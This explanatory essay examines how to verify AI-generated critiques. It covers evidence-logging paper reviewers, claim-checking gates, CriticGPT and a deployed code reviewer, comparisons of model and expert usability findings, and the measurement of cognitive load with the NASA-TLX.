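In claim verification, a model was given a claim from the paper and had to find a weakness in it without seeing the review. GPT-4o, the judge, classified more than 80% of the responses as different from the human reviewer's criticism. Human evaluators often find different problems too, so this difference doesn't make the responses wrong. But Ou and colleagues read some of them and found them overly generic, and in some cases the model wrote that the paper didn't discuss the claim at all.

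Newer models would probably do better on all three tasks, but identifying the disputed claim is only the first step towards a witness, because the reader also needs evidence that the reviewer is right. Even with the criticism and the disputed claim in front of them, the experts barely agreed on whether the criticism was well founded (alpha was below 0.2).

### Following a finding back to its source

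In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) built an AI reviewer for scientific papers that has to collect its evidence as it reads. At each step, the agent opens a section or searches for a term, and can log claims from the paper, questions and notes. Each claim is marked as to be verified, supported, weak or invalid, and each question as open, partially answered or resolved. Every entry has an identifier and a record of where in the paper it came from. When the agent adds a strength or weakness to its review, it has to cite log entries, and the program rejects any point that cites none or cites an entry that doesn't exist.

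Fang and colleagues describe its review of a paper on Surf3R, a method for reconstructing 3D surfaces from photographs. The review took 30 steps, and one of its findings developed as follows:

1. The agent read the abstract and logged the claim that Surf3R completes a scene in under 10 seconds. It marked the claim "to be verified" and noted that the abstract specified neither the hardware nor the number of photographs.
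2. It read the introduction, method and experiments, logged more claims, and reread the section that tests the system with parts removed.
3. It searched the paper for phrases such as "10 seconds", "GPU" and "inference time". The paper said that training had used 32 graphics processors, but the agent found nothing about the hardware for running the finished system.
4. At step 23, it changed the status of the ten-second claim to "invalid".
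5. At the end, it wrote a weakness saying that the paper gives no hardware specifications or number of photographs for the ten-second claim, and cited the claim and three notes.

A reader can repeat those searches in a few minutes, so the log is reasonable evidence of an omission, which is otherwise hard to prove. The log also shows that the agent marked the ten-second claim "invalid" when "weak" would have been a better status, since the agent had found that the claim lacked details, not that it was false. The final review criticizes the claim only for lacking details.

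Two human reviewers audited a sample of 120 points, made up of two strengths and two weaknesses from each of 30 reviews. They checked whether the cited log entries supported each point, and whether those entries were faithful to the paper:

| Test | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The cited entries support the review point | 118 of 120 points | 98.3% |
| The cited entry is faithful to the paper | 150 of 172 entries | 87.2% |
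| The point passes both tests | 101 of 120 points | 84.2% |

A point passed both tests only if every entry it cited was faithful, so a single bad entry was enough to fail it.

The first two figures differ because one test compares the finding with the log, and the other compares the log with the paper. If a log entry says that the expense form has 38 fields when it has only 28, the entry fully supports the finding "The form has more than 30 fields". A reader who checked only the log would accept this false finding.

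Both kinds of mistake that the auditors describe passed the first test. In one log entry, the agent had taken an error rate of 0.5251 from the wrong row of a table, instead of the correct 0.5336. Both figures were well below the rival method's 0.7023, so the review's conclusion was still right. Another entry concerned a paper on shrinking a language model, in which heavy compression reduced computation by only 38%. The agent added its own explanation, that the uncompressed parts account for most of the remaining computation, but attributed it to the paper. The explanation may be correct, but the cited passage doesn't establish it, and the review repeated it when describing one of the paper's weaknesses.

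Half of the audited points were strengths, so 84.2% is not an accuracy rate for reported defects. The auditors also checked only whether the evidence was sound, not whether the weaknesses were important or whether the cited entries had led the model to its judgment. Still, keeping the log seems to make critiques more specific. LLM judges scored the reviews on how clearly they identified the part of the paper at issue, and the score fell from 0.64 to 0.26 when Fang and colleagues replaced the log with free-form reasoning.

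A traceable review can also omit most of a paper's errors. Fang and colleagues tested ProReviewer on altered versions of 115 papers, each with one deliberate logical error. It reported 27% of the errors, and the best competing system reported 21%. In a sample of the unreported errors, ProReviewer had recorded the inconsistency in its log but left it out of the review in 44% of the cases where the error was an altered conclusion. A reader who gets the log as well as the review could find some of these errors.

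### How much evidence to demand

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from running code. Its system checks the claims in a research paper, rather than a reviewer's criticisms of the paper. It extracts the claims and applies the relevant checks to each one, such as searching earlier research, reviewing derivations step by step, comparing the paper with its code, and examining whether the experiments justify the conclusions. For some claims, an agent also runs the code.

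A program can run successfully without testing the claim. FactReview therefore counts a result only if its dataset, metric and model match the claim. If the code crashes, the agent has up to three rounds to correct software versions, file paths and launch settings, but it must leave the experiment unchanged.

In one run, the agent produced particularly clear evidence about a paper's claim that its system generated 3D city scenes according to written instructions. The agent ran the system on the same scene with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district", and kept everything else fixed. The part of the program that draws the textures received identical descriptions both times. Anyone with the code can repeat this test and see why it casts doubt on the claim, even without expertise in 3D graphics.

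Such evidence was rare in the 300 papers Yue and colleagues evaluated. Only 28 had code repositories. After repairs, the agent completed at least one experiment for 14 of these, and only eight yielded a result that matched a claim closely enough to count. Switching off execution raised the rate of wrongly supported claims in the 28 papers from 6.5% to 8.0%. Removing the examination of experimental design raised the rate more, from 6.8% to 12.7% across all 300 papers. Most of FactReview's performance therefore comes from careful reading, even though execution gives the most convincing evidence when it works.

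FactReview labels each claim Supported, Flawed, Questioned or Unverified. A Flawed claim contains a demonstrated error, while a Questioned one faces a specific doubt that the authors might be able to resolve. An evidence gate determines when a claim can count as Supported. If m checks apply to a claim and n of them find sufficient supporting evidence, the three gate levels require:

Lenient: n ≥ 1

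Moderate: n ≥ 2m/3, rounded up

Strict: n = m

For a claim with four applicable checks, that means one, three or four of them. A claim with an unresolved contradiction fails at every level.

Yue and colleagues compared the labels with those of human annotators. False support is the share of claims the annotators considered Flawed or Questioned that the system labeled Supported. Coverage is the share of claims the annotators considered Supported that the system labeled the same way. The comparison included Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, which used the same underlying model and received the same verification instructions:

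| System | False support | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 15.3% | 81.7% |
| FactReview, Moderate gate | 6.8% | 77.6% |
| FactReview, Lenient gate | 10.4% | 84.7% |

With the Moderate gate, FactReview wrongly supported fewer than half as many claims as Codex but recognized slightly fewer sound ones. With the Lenient gate, it did better than Codex on both measures. The Lenient gate accepted about 110 more of the 3,050 doubtful claims than the Moderate gate did, and about 290 more of the 4,033 sound ones. Which gate is better depends on how much harm a wrongly accepted claim does.

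Much of the advantage over Codex came from having an ordinary program choose the label. A language model assesses the individual pieces of evidence, and the program applies the rules that turn these assessments into a label. When Yue and colleagues gave a language model the same evidence and the complete rules and let it choose the label, false support rose from 6.8% to 12.4%, eliminating about two-thirds of the advantage.

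The annotators built their reference list by correcting and adding to claims that FactReview's own pipeline had extracted, which might have favored FactReview. But this is unlikely to explain FactReview's lower false-support rate, because any claim Codex failed to extract counted as Unverified, which could only lower Codex's rate.

### Applying the rules to a critic's findings

A finding in a critique is also a claim, so much of this procedure could work for critics. False support would be the share of false findings that the checker accepts, and coverage the share of true findings it accepts. Test conditions would also have to match. If a critic reports that the expense form loses receipts, the test has to use the version of the form under review, the same type of user account and the same kind of file. It would also make sense to keep Unverified separate from Flawed, because one failed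 attempt to reproduce a bug doesn't prove there is no bug.

Suppose a model reports 100 true and 100 false findings about a company's systems, and the checker has the same error rates as in Yue and colleagues' test, though the rates might be quite different for critics. The Moderate gate would let through about 78 true findings and 7 false ones, raising precision from 50% to 92%. Precision would be 89% with the Lenient gate and 84% with Codex as the checker. The Moderate gate, the strictest of these three options, would also block about 22 true findings.

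The numbers would probably differ, partly because a research paper contains tables, proofs and descriptions of experiments meant to support its claims, while an expense form comes with no argument for its 28 fields. A paper's claim also usually includes the standard for judging it, such as higher accuracy than a rival on a particular dataset. A critic who says "The form has too many fields" would first have to name a standard, such as a company rule that a simple expense claim should take less than five minutes.

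Yue and colleagues' human study gives more direct evidence about findings. Ten graduate students with reviewing experience examined findings that were missing from human reviews of the same papers. After inspecting the evidence, they accepted 84.6% of FactReview's findings and 72.9% of Codex's. In a separate test, students writing reviews identified an average of 9.4 known issues per paper in 25 minutes with a FactReview report, including time spent checking evidence, and 5.6 in 96 minutes without assistance. This suggests that people can check findings quickly when the evidence is at hand, although students in the first test did not accept about one in seven of FactReview's extra findings.

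### When the checker makes a mistake

Marro and colleagues' definition assumes that a checker never upholds an invalid witness. Real checkers sometimes do, and they can also reject valid ones. In one of the mathematical disputes, the model that gave the answer conceded that it had confused two ways of measuring the size of an operator. GPT-3.5, one of the judges, wrote that the critique was valid but ruled against it. The other judges upheld the critique, and because the judges disagreed, the rules required a person to decide the case. If all the judges had made the same mistake, as models often do, the case would not have been referred to a person.

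Marro and colleagues argue that weak models can still be good checkers. GPT-3.5 agreed with GPT-5.4, which they used as the standard of correctness, on about 95% of critiques, even though GPT-3.5 could answer few of the questions itself. That score may partly reflect the mix of cases, because the panel upheld more than 90% of the critiques it judged, and a judge that upheld everything would also have looked accurate. The ranking of the eight models also hardly changed when a weak model replaced the human adjudicators. But people had decided only a few dozen disputes out of nearly 1,900 results, so replacing them could not have affected the ranking much.

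Human checkers also disagree. In Yue and colleagues' study, two annotators independently labeled 500 claims and disagreed on the status of about one in six (82.6% agreement, kappa 0.757). Experts in the CLAIMCHECK study agreed much less about whether a criticism was well founded.

A failing test proves only that the program and the test disagree, and the test may be wrong. Suppose a critic claims that a company's expense form doesn't enforce the spending limit, and supplies a test that fails because the form accepts a €60 dinner. The test fails on every computer, but if the limit is €75, the form is right to accept the dinner and the finding is false. The checker has to compare the expected result with the company's rules as well as run the test.

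The best reply to this objection is that a witness lets others find the mistake. An employee who knows the limit can see at once what is wrong with the dinner test. If the critique had said only that the form has "poor validation", the employee would have had no specific claim to correct.

### Defects without a short witness

Marro and colleagues say that their method suits only domains where wrong answers usually have short, checkable proofs of error, and that subjective evaluation lacks such proofs. The claim that a form overwhelms people is hard to check for the same reason. The evidence would have to come from many people using the form, and a checker would need far more than an hour to examine it.

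Some ordinary software faults are also hard to demonstrate. The expense system might lose a claim only when two employees press "submit" at almost the same moment. A critic that reads the code might correctly suspect this but be unable to trigger it.

Even in mathematics, some errors survived because nobody produced a valid witness against them. Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, and it judged 160 pairs (4.2%) to be incompatible, which means at least one answer in each must be wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs with an answer from GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% when both answers came from the four strongest models. This comparison can't detect an error that both answers share, so more errors may have survived.

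A milder version of the view can accommodate these cases. It treats a finding without confirmable evidence as unresolved instead of false, and calls for more evidence before anyone takes expensive action on it. The company would not redesign its form just because a model called it overwhelming, but it might ask a few employees what they think. The stricter version, which ignores such findings, makes sense mainly when critics produce too many of them to follow up.

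The strict version also discards findings that are wrong in detail but point to a real problem. Under Marro and colleagues' rules, a critic loses if it names the wrong error, for example by calling a proof circular when the proof omits a case. Suppose a critic reports that the expense form rejects photos larger than 5 MB, when it actually rejects every photo from one brand of phone. A checker uploads a 6 MB photo from another brand of phone, sees the form accept it and rejects the finding, while employees with the affected phones still can't file their claims.

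## The view that critiques are leads for someone else to sort

People who hold this view let a model report suspected problems and leave confirmation to a second stage, which can be a person, a program or another model. Suppose a model reads the expense system's code and reports that a claim may disappear when two employees submit at the same moment, though it couldn't make this happen. A strict demand for evidence would have kept this out of the critique. Once it is reported, an engineer with access to the server's records might settle the question in ten minutes.

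Their reason is that the two kinds of error are not equally easy to repair. A false finding is on the list, where somebody can examine it and cross it out. A missed defect is on no list, and may stay hidden until employees start asking where their money is. If the sorter only works through the critic's list, then

Final recall = critic's recall × share of true findings the sorter keeps

Sorting can therefore raise precision but not recall. If a form has 15 real defects, a cautious critic might report six findings, all true and all different, for a recall of 40% that no sorter could raise. A less cautious critic might report 30 findings, of which 12 are true. If a sorter keeps 11 of the true findings and three of the 18 false ones, the final list has a precision of 79% and a recall of 73%.

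Critics that filter their own findings leave out some true ones. Fang and colleagues' reviewing agent recorded some of the planted errors in its log but left them out of the review.

Anthropic's *Code Review* documents a service that automates the two stages when reviewing proposed code changes. Several agents each look for a different class of problem, and a verification step then checks what they report against the code's actual behavior to filter out false positives.

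### CriticGPT

CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticize code written by ChatGPT, was an influential early test of this division of labor. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid contractors rate answers and the model learns to produce answers that get high ratings. This works badly when the contractors overlook mistakes. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT as a way to point out possible mistakes to the contractors, who would still make the judgment.

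The researchers trained CriticGPT mainly on planted bugs. A contractor edited a ChatGPT answer to insert a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it in code review. To keep the bugs difficult, contractors had to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't enforce this strictly. The same contractor then compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or a made-up problem, and they also gave it an overall rating. A separate reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

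Planting the bugs gave the raters a known error to check each critique against. When the code had no known bug, they often disagreed about which critique was better, and critics trained only on such comparisons did much worse.

The researchers found that critics that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, partly because a long list is more likely to include any given problem. They therefore added a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, that lets the user choose a point on this trade-off. It works as follows:

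1. The program forces the critic to quote a passage of the code and comment on it, and samples four versions.
2. It keeps the two versions with the highest reward-model scores and makes the critic continue each with another quoted passage, again four times.
3. After four rounds it has 28 candidate critiques, and picks the one with the highest value of

rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights

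Here rm_score is the reward model's score and num_highlights is the number of quoted passages. Suppose one critique has two highlights and a score of 1.0, and a second has five and a score of 0.4. With a modifier of 0.1, the first ranks higher, by 1.2 to 0.9. With a modifier of 0.3, the second ranks higher, by 1.9 to 1.6. The standard setting produced about four highlights per critique, but McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would help raters most. The reward model's score also predicts what human raters will like, which isn't quite the same as what is true, so a critique describing a plausible but invented problem could still score well.

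One of their examples shows the mix of criticisms that someone would have to sort. ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT wrote that a similarly named folder would pass the test, which anyone can confirm because "/safedir-old" begins with the same characters. It also listed as a problem that the function opened files only for reading, although the task hadn't asked for anything else.

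Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of other contractors in 63% of comparisons on bugs that ChatGPT had produced naturally. The human critics had a median of five years of Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. The raters, who came from the same pool, didn't know who or what had written a critique, but they saw a description of the known bug. They agreed more about whether a critique had caught that bug than about whether it contained an invented one.

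In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. They often deleted comments and rarely added any. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks. They were much more comprehensive than critiques by unaided contractors but contained more invented bugs and nitpicks, so the sorting was only partly successful. Overall, raters preferred the resulting critiques to unaided ones 60% of the time, slightly less often than they preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to unaided ones.

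McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, second contractors rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and the critiques may have persuaded some reviewers to give a lower rating than they should have. Supporters of this view would still call the result a success, even though reviewers found no problem that serious in about three-quarters of the flagged answers.

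### From CriticGPT to a deployed reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI reviewer that developers use daily. CriticGPT had access only to short pieces of code. When the researchers gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Some of the earlier trade-off between catching issues and avoiding false alarms therefore came from the critic's limited access to the code. Some of it remains, and developers can shift the balance through their instructions.

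What changed most was OpenAI's preferred balance. Trębacz and colleagues accept somewhat lower recall in the deployed reviewer because people stop using a noisy tool. They want findings that maximize

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Under this formula, if checking a finding takes 5 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 15, and catching a real defect saves 10 hours, a finding is worth reporting if it has at least a 3.3% chance of being true. If catching the defect would save only 30 minutes, the chance has to be at least 44%. This is why a faint suspicion that the form loses claims belongs on the list and a doubtful complaint about a label doesn't.

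For checks used in training code-writing models, Trębacz and colleagues still prioritize catching mistakes and tolerate oversensitivity, since no developer has to read the false alarms. So OpenAI now filters findings before reporting them only when false ones would take up human attention.

Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments. That is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many of the comments were correct, because a developer may ignore a real defect or make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer.

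Another way to get more leads is to use different critics. In Song's experiment with planted errors, the model that had written the material and a different model each reviewed it once, and only 41% of the errors found by either were found by both. Together, the two reviews caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the model that had written the material. However, the pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by the stronger of the outside models, so the gain may have come from that model's ability and not from using different critics.

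### Defects that people miss

Free reporting is worth the trouble only if the extra findings include real defects that people would have missed. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, looked for such defects in reviews of 600 machine-learning papers by people and by five automated systems. They pooled the flaws that anyone had reported, removed the invalid ones, and divided the rest into critical flaws, such as errors of method, and minor ones, such as unclear notation:

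| Reviewer | Critical flaws found | Minor flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 31% | 25% |
| Reviewer2 | 64% | 47% |
| DeepReview | 35% | 23% |
| TreeReview | 25% | 32% |
| CycleReviewer | 22% | 18% |
| SEA | 20% | 21% |

About 3.6% of the flaws Reviewer2 reported were invalid, compared with 16.2% for CycleReviewer. If those rates are right, Reviewer2 is close to an ideal source of leads.

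But a language model, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided which flaws were valid. Fifteen senior researchers rechecked its verdicts on 25 papers and agreed with it 78.2% of the time, with an F1 of 0.880 for valid flaws. At that level of agreement, F1 can reach at most about 0.878, and only if the model and the researchers never rejected the same flaw. The reported figure is slightly higher, presumably because of rounding or averaging. Nearly all the agreement was therefore on flaws that both considered valid, so the recheck provides almost no evidence that the model can recognize an invented one.

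Phan and colleagues also report that every invalid flaw was minor and that no reviewer, human or automated, invented a critical one. This is probably because the judge was told to rate severity only for valid flaws, so an invented critical flaw would have received no rating.

Their case studies are better evidence that people and models find different flaws. For one paper on training models to work in unfamiliar settings, the final list had 20 valid flaws, all minor. Reviewer2 alone found nine, the three human reviewers alone found nine, and both found the other two. For example, Reviewer2 flagged a derivation that assumed the gradients of different parameters were independent, while a human reviewer pointed out that the paper never measured a property it claimed to promote. Reviewer2 also criticized the paper for not explaining how much computation its method needed. The paper reported training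 times of 4,292 seconds for its method and 5,443 for a common alternative, so a sorter with the paper open could dismiss that criticism in a minute.

The number of leads in a model's critique may be a poor measure of the quality of the work. People found significantly more of the critical flaws in papers that conferences later rejected than in accepted ones, but none of the automated systems showed a significant difference. The difference was slightly larger for Reviewer2 than for people, but Reviewer2's results varied too much from paper to paper to rule out chance.

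Campos, Marques and Nakamura (2025), in *Will AI also replace inspectors?*, compared four usability specialists with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of them inspected 16 screenshots of a prototype for monitoring children in intensive care. The specialists found 72 defects between them, and the models added 55 that no specialist had reported:

| Source of findings | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
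| Four specialists | 92% | 57% |
| Gemini | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 41% |
| Both models | 82% | 70% |
| Specialists and Gemini | 88% | 84% |
| Specialists and GPT-4o | 87% | 72% |

The last recall figure looks like a mistake. GPT-4o found 28 defects that the specialists had missed, which would bring specialists plus GPT-4o to 100 of 127, or 79%. Specialists plus Gemini is the best pair either way.

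In this study the researchers decided what counted as a defect. One classified all the reports, two usability experts reviewed the classification, and they discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. Nobody tested the findings with users. The researchers pooled the lists to calculate the combined results, so the 88% is the precision of the material a sorter would start with. To find the 55 new defects, a sorter would have to read 176 reports from the models, including 31 false ones and 38 duplicates.

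Some of the false reports were easy to refute. One from Gemini described two buttons as different shades of green when they had the same color code. Other reports were of missing feedback or validation, which nobody can judge from a screenshot. Campos and colleagues counted these as false, but a developer with the finished software might find that some are true.

Shristi Shrestha and Anas Mahmoud at Louisiana State University had GPT-4o review the source code of 15 app screens, and 15 professional app developers judged the findings. *Can AI Spot Problems with Apps' User Interface Design Better than Users?* (Hahne, 2026), the university's account of the study, reports that the developers accepted about 82% of them. GPT-4o also found roughly twice as many usability problems per screen as the developers did. On one login screen, only GPT-4o found that the app didn't check an email address until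 the user had also typed a password and tried to log in. A short, plain request uncovered more of the deeper problems than a detailed checklist, which supports letting the model report freely. But the developers considered some of its warnings trivial, and their acceptance of a finding shows only that professionals who read it found it convincing.

### What the sorter has to be able to do

The arithmetic at the start of this section assumed a good sorter. Suppose a worse one keeps eight of the freer critic's 12 true findings and nine of its 18 false ones. Precision is then 47% and recall 53%, so the company might prefer the cautious critic's six reliable findings.

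McAleese and colleagues found a task on which people couldn't sort critiques well. They showed contractors a correct and an incorrect solution to a hard programming problem, with a critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and couldn't run the code. The critiques didn't help significantly, because the critic had missed the bugs and the contractors had no other way to find out which solution worked. They could have found out by running the code on test cases, as the researchers did, so the tools people have for sorting critiques can matter as much as their expertise.

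A convincing false finding can also make the sorter's judgment worse than it would have been without help. OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), says that contractors sometimes made rating mistakes after seeing invented bugs, but not how often. A company could measure this for its own reviewers by adding a few known false findings to the list and counting how many they accept.

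A list of leads may also narrow what people look for. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques rarely added comments, and their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. Campos and colleagues' specialists, who worked without AI, reported dozens of defects that neither model found. A company that wants both what people find and what the model finds should therefore have people inspect the form before they read the model's list. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may treat a review without findings as a guarantee that the code is safe.

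Sorting also has to take little effort. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, found that it can take a lot, as a later section describes. The effort depends heavily on the type of finding. An engineer can test whether the expense form loses a receipt, but an employee asked to sort the finding "The form overwhelms users" can only add another opinion.

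## The view that claims about load must be measured in people

Watching twenty employees file real claims would be a better test of whether the expense form overwhelms people than collecting twenty opinions about its layout. Some researchers go further and say that "high cognitive load" describes people doing a task, not a screen. If they are right, a language model or an experienced usability specialist who inspects the form can only predict load. The prediction may be correct, but confirming it requires testing the form on people with a claim to file.

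### Cognitive load theory

They hold this view because load depends on what a person already knows. According to cognitive load theory, which educational psychologists have developed since the 1980s, working memory can hold only a few new items, and only briefly, but these limits largely disappear for material a person has already learned. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, give the word "characteristics" as an example. A fluent reader recognizes it as one unit, while someone learning to read English has to work through many separate squiggles. The researchers conclude that measures of complexity that ignore a person's knowledge are "largely useless". By that standard, counting the form's 28 fields does not measure load.

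The theory distinguishes two sources of load. Intrinsic load comes from the task itself, and grows with the number of things a person must consider together. In Excel, for example, people can learn the bold and italic buttons separately, but to draw a chart they have to understand several connected things at once (Darejeh, Marcus and colleagues, 2026, *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing*). Extraneous load comes from the way a system presents the task, for example through clutter, unclear navigation or related information on different screens.

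In the expense form, dividing a hotel bill between two projects adds intrinsic load, and remembering a project code from an earlier page adds extraneous load. A critic who blames the form is claiming that it adds extraneous load. If employees find filing expenses exhausting, the cause could still be the company's complicated rules, which a new layout would not change.

Researchers have disagreed about a third type, germane load, which is the effort that goes into learning. In 1998, Sweller and colleagues assumed that when a better design reduced extraneous load, germane load replaced it. Total load should then have stayed the same, but many experiments found that it fell. Sweller and colleagues now say that germane load adds nothing to the total, and they use the term for the working memory a person devotes to the task itself. Darejeh and colleagues, who include Sweller, list only intrinsic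 and extraneous load. Some questionnaires, such as those in *Development and Validation of Two Instruments*, still measure all three.

### How workload differs

Workload is a broader idea, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1970s and 1980s to study pilots. Hart (2006) includes time pressure, physical effort and frustration as well as mental demand in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*. An employee whose page keeps freezing may find the work very frustrating without having much to remember.

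Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, cite a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload, and advise against using the term interchangeably with cognitive load. They also describe three studies of websites in which workload and usability were independent. Even a correct list of a form's usability problems may therefore be a poor guide to how demanding people find the form.

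### Performance, second tasks and bodily signals

The simplest approach is to record how long people take and how many mistakes they make. These performance measures were the most common kind in the 87 usability studies that Darejeh and colleagues reviewed. But *Measuring mental workload in assistive wearable devices* points out that people can keep their performance steady by trying harder or changing their strategy, so someone may file a claim without errors and still find it exhausting. Babaei and colleagues add that performance can also affect perceived load, because people who do badly at a task may rate it as more demanding.

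Another method has people do a second task alongside the main one, such as tapping a foot to a steady rhythm. If the tapping becomes less regular, the main task is presumably using more of their capacity. According to *Development and Validation of Two Instruments*, the second task also disturbs the main one and adds its own load, and the results cannot show which type of load has increased. *A Current View on Dual-Task Paradigms and Their Limitations* (Esmaeili Bijarsari, 2021) found that there is no standard procedure, which makes results from different studies hard to compare.

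Researchers can record pupil size, heart rate and the skin's electrical activity throughout a task and see when a signal changes. Darejeh and colleagues class these as indirect measures because emotion and fatigue affect them too. An employee's pupils might widen at a confusing field or at the news that the company will not refund a €400 flight. Electrodes on the scalp measure brain activity more directly, but they are intrusive and take a long time to set up.

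### The NASA-TLX

Most researchers who measure workload use the NASA-TLX questionnaire. Each of its six scales runs from 0 to 100, in steps of 5. Here is how one employee might rate the expense form:

| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and perceiving the task required | 80 | 5 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it required | 5 | 0 |
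| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the person felt | 60 | 3 |
| Performance | How well the person did, from good (0) to poor (100) | 30 | 1 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work | 70 | 4 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged the person felt | 55 | 2 |

The weights come from a separate step in which the person sees all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the more relevant one in each. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picks it. The two ways of calculating an overall score can give quite different results:

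Weighted score = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15 = 1,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 67

Raw score = sum of ratings ÷ 6 = 300 ÷ 6 = 50

Hart and Staveland, who developed the questionnaire, intended the weights to reduce differences between raters. Babaei and colleagues recommend the raw score, citing a later analysis that attributed the reduction to averaging alone. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) favors the full weighted procedure because the two scores can differ greatly in particular cases. Hart counted 29 studies that compared the two scores. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. Either score is defensible if the same one is used for every form being compared.

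Babaei and colleagues also tested whether NASA-TLX scores would rise when a task was made harder. They had 98 people type sentences with a single key, pressing it when the right group of letters lit up. Each group stayed lit for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard one. People with the hard version needed about twice as many steps per character (11.81, compared with 5.64). But their average raw score was 48, compared with 52 for people with the easy version, and the difference was not statistically significant. A second workload questionnaire didn't distinguish the versions either.

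This result is only weak evidence against the questionnaire, because the hard version may not have been much more demanding. It had twice as many steps, but each lasted half as long, so both groups spent between five and six seconds on each character. People with the hard version could also have let the letters go round again instead of hurrying. Each person rated only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with. Scores also varied so much from person to person that a study of this size could reliably detect only a difference of at least about ten points. Hart says that when ratings don't change, it is almost impossible to tell whether the questionnaire missed a real difference in workload or there was none.

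Darejeh and colleagues are more positive, because NASA-TLX scores in the studies they reviewed tended to agree with measures such as task time, though few of those studies formally tested the questionnaire's validity. In *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, Matthews, De Winter and Hancock note that ratings often disagree with bodily signals and performance, and question whether all three reflect a single thing called workload. The company should therefore choose its main measure before the test, so that it can't later pick whichever one supports the critique.

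### What counts as high

No NASA-TLX score marks the point at which a task becomes too much. Hart called such a point a "redline" and thought a generally useful one was a long way off. Babaei and colleagues cite one review of 556 papers in which the average score was 42, and another in which scores ranged from 6.21 to 88.5. People in two of the samples only had to wait, yet their average scores were 12.0 and 14.8. An expense form that scores 50 is above the average of 42, but that average covers many kinds of tasks and doesn't show how much paperwork is too much. A score of 80 also doesn't mean a third more workload than 60, because the steps on the scale are not equal.

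So "high" has to mean higher than something else, for a particular task and a particular group of people. A testable version of the finding would be that new employees filing a travel claim with several receipts report a higher workload with the one-page form than with a version that shows the same fields a few at a time.

Ideally, each employee would try both versions, with half starting on each, because Hart warns that a very different experience just before a task can influence its rating. The choice of employees also matters. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 34 finance professionals who valued a company with GPT-4o's help. Signs of extraneous load in the chat transcripts were associated with lower-quality work, especially among less experienced participants. A test on the accounting department could therefore miss a problem that new employees have.

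### How experts' predictions turned out

Critics might not need to test every finding if their predictions were usually right. Nobody seems to have checked a large number of experts' predictions about load, but several studies have compared experts' predictions of usability problems with what happened to users.

In *Understanding inspection methods* (2001), Cockton and Woolrych had 99 analysts, working in groups, apply heuristic evaluation to the drawing editor in an early version of PowerPoint. The researchers then designed user tests to cover every predicted problem, and 65% of the predictions proved false. *Sale Must End* (2002), by the same researchers, explains how a real flaw can still lead to a false prediction. A misleading message in the status bar, for example, does no harm if users never read the status bar. Cockton and Woolrych also found that adding analysts uncovered more real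 problems but made the combined list less accurate, because a false prediction stays on the list if even one analyst fails to eliminate it.

An undated newsletter from the consultancy Human Factors International combines three older comparisons, one of them about a coffeemaker, between the problems experts predicted and the problems users had. Of all these problems, 36% were predicted and happened to users, 43% were only predicted, and 21% only happened to users. So 54% of the predictions were false alarms, and the experts missed 37% of the problems users had.

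Experts did better in a study of a New York hotel's booking website. In *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing*, Lauesen and Musgrove (2005) analyzed reports from 17 leading usability teams. Eight teams inspected the site, and nine tested it with users.

| Comparison | Predictions that users did not confirm | User problems that experts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cockton and Woolrych, drawing editor | 65% | Not given |
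| Human Factors International, three studies | 54% | 37% |
| Lauesen and Musgrove, hotel website | 32% (34 of 106) | 35% (39 of 111) |

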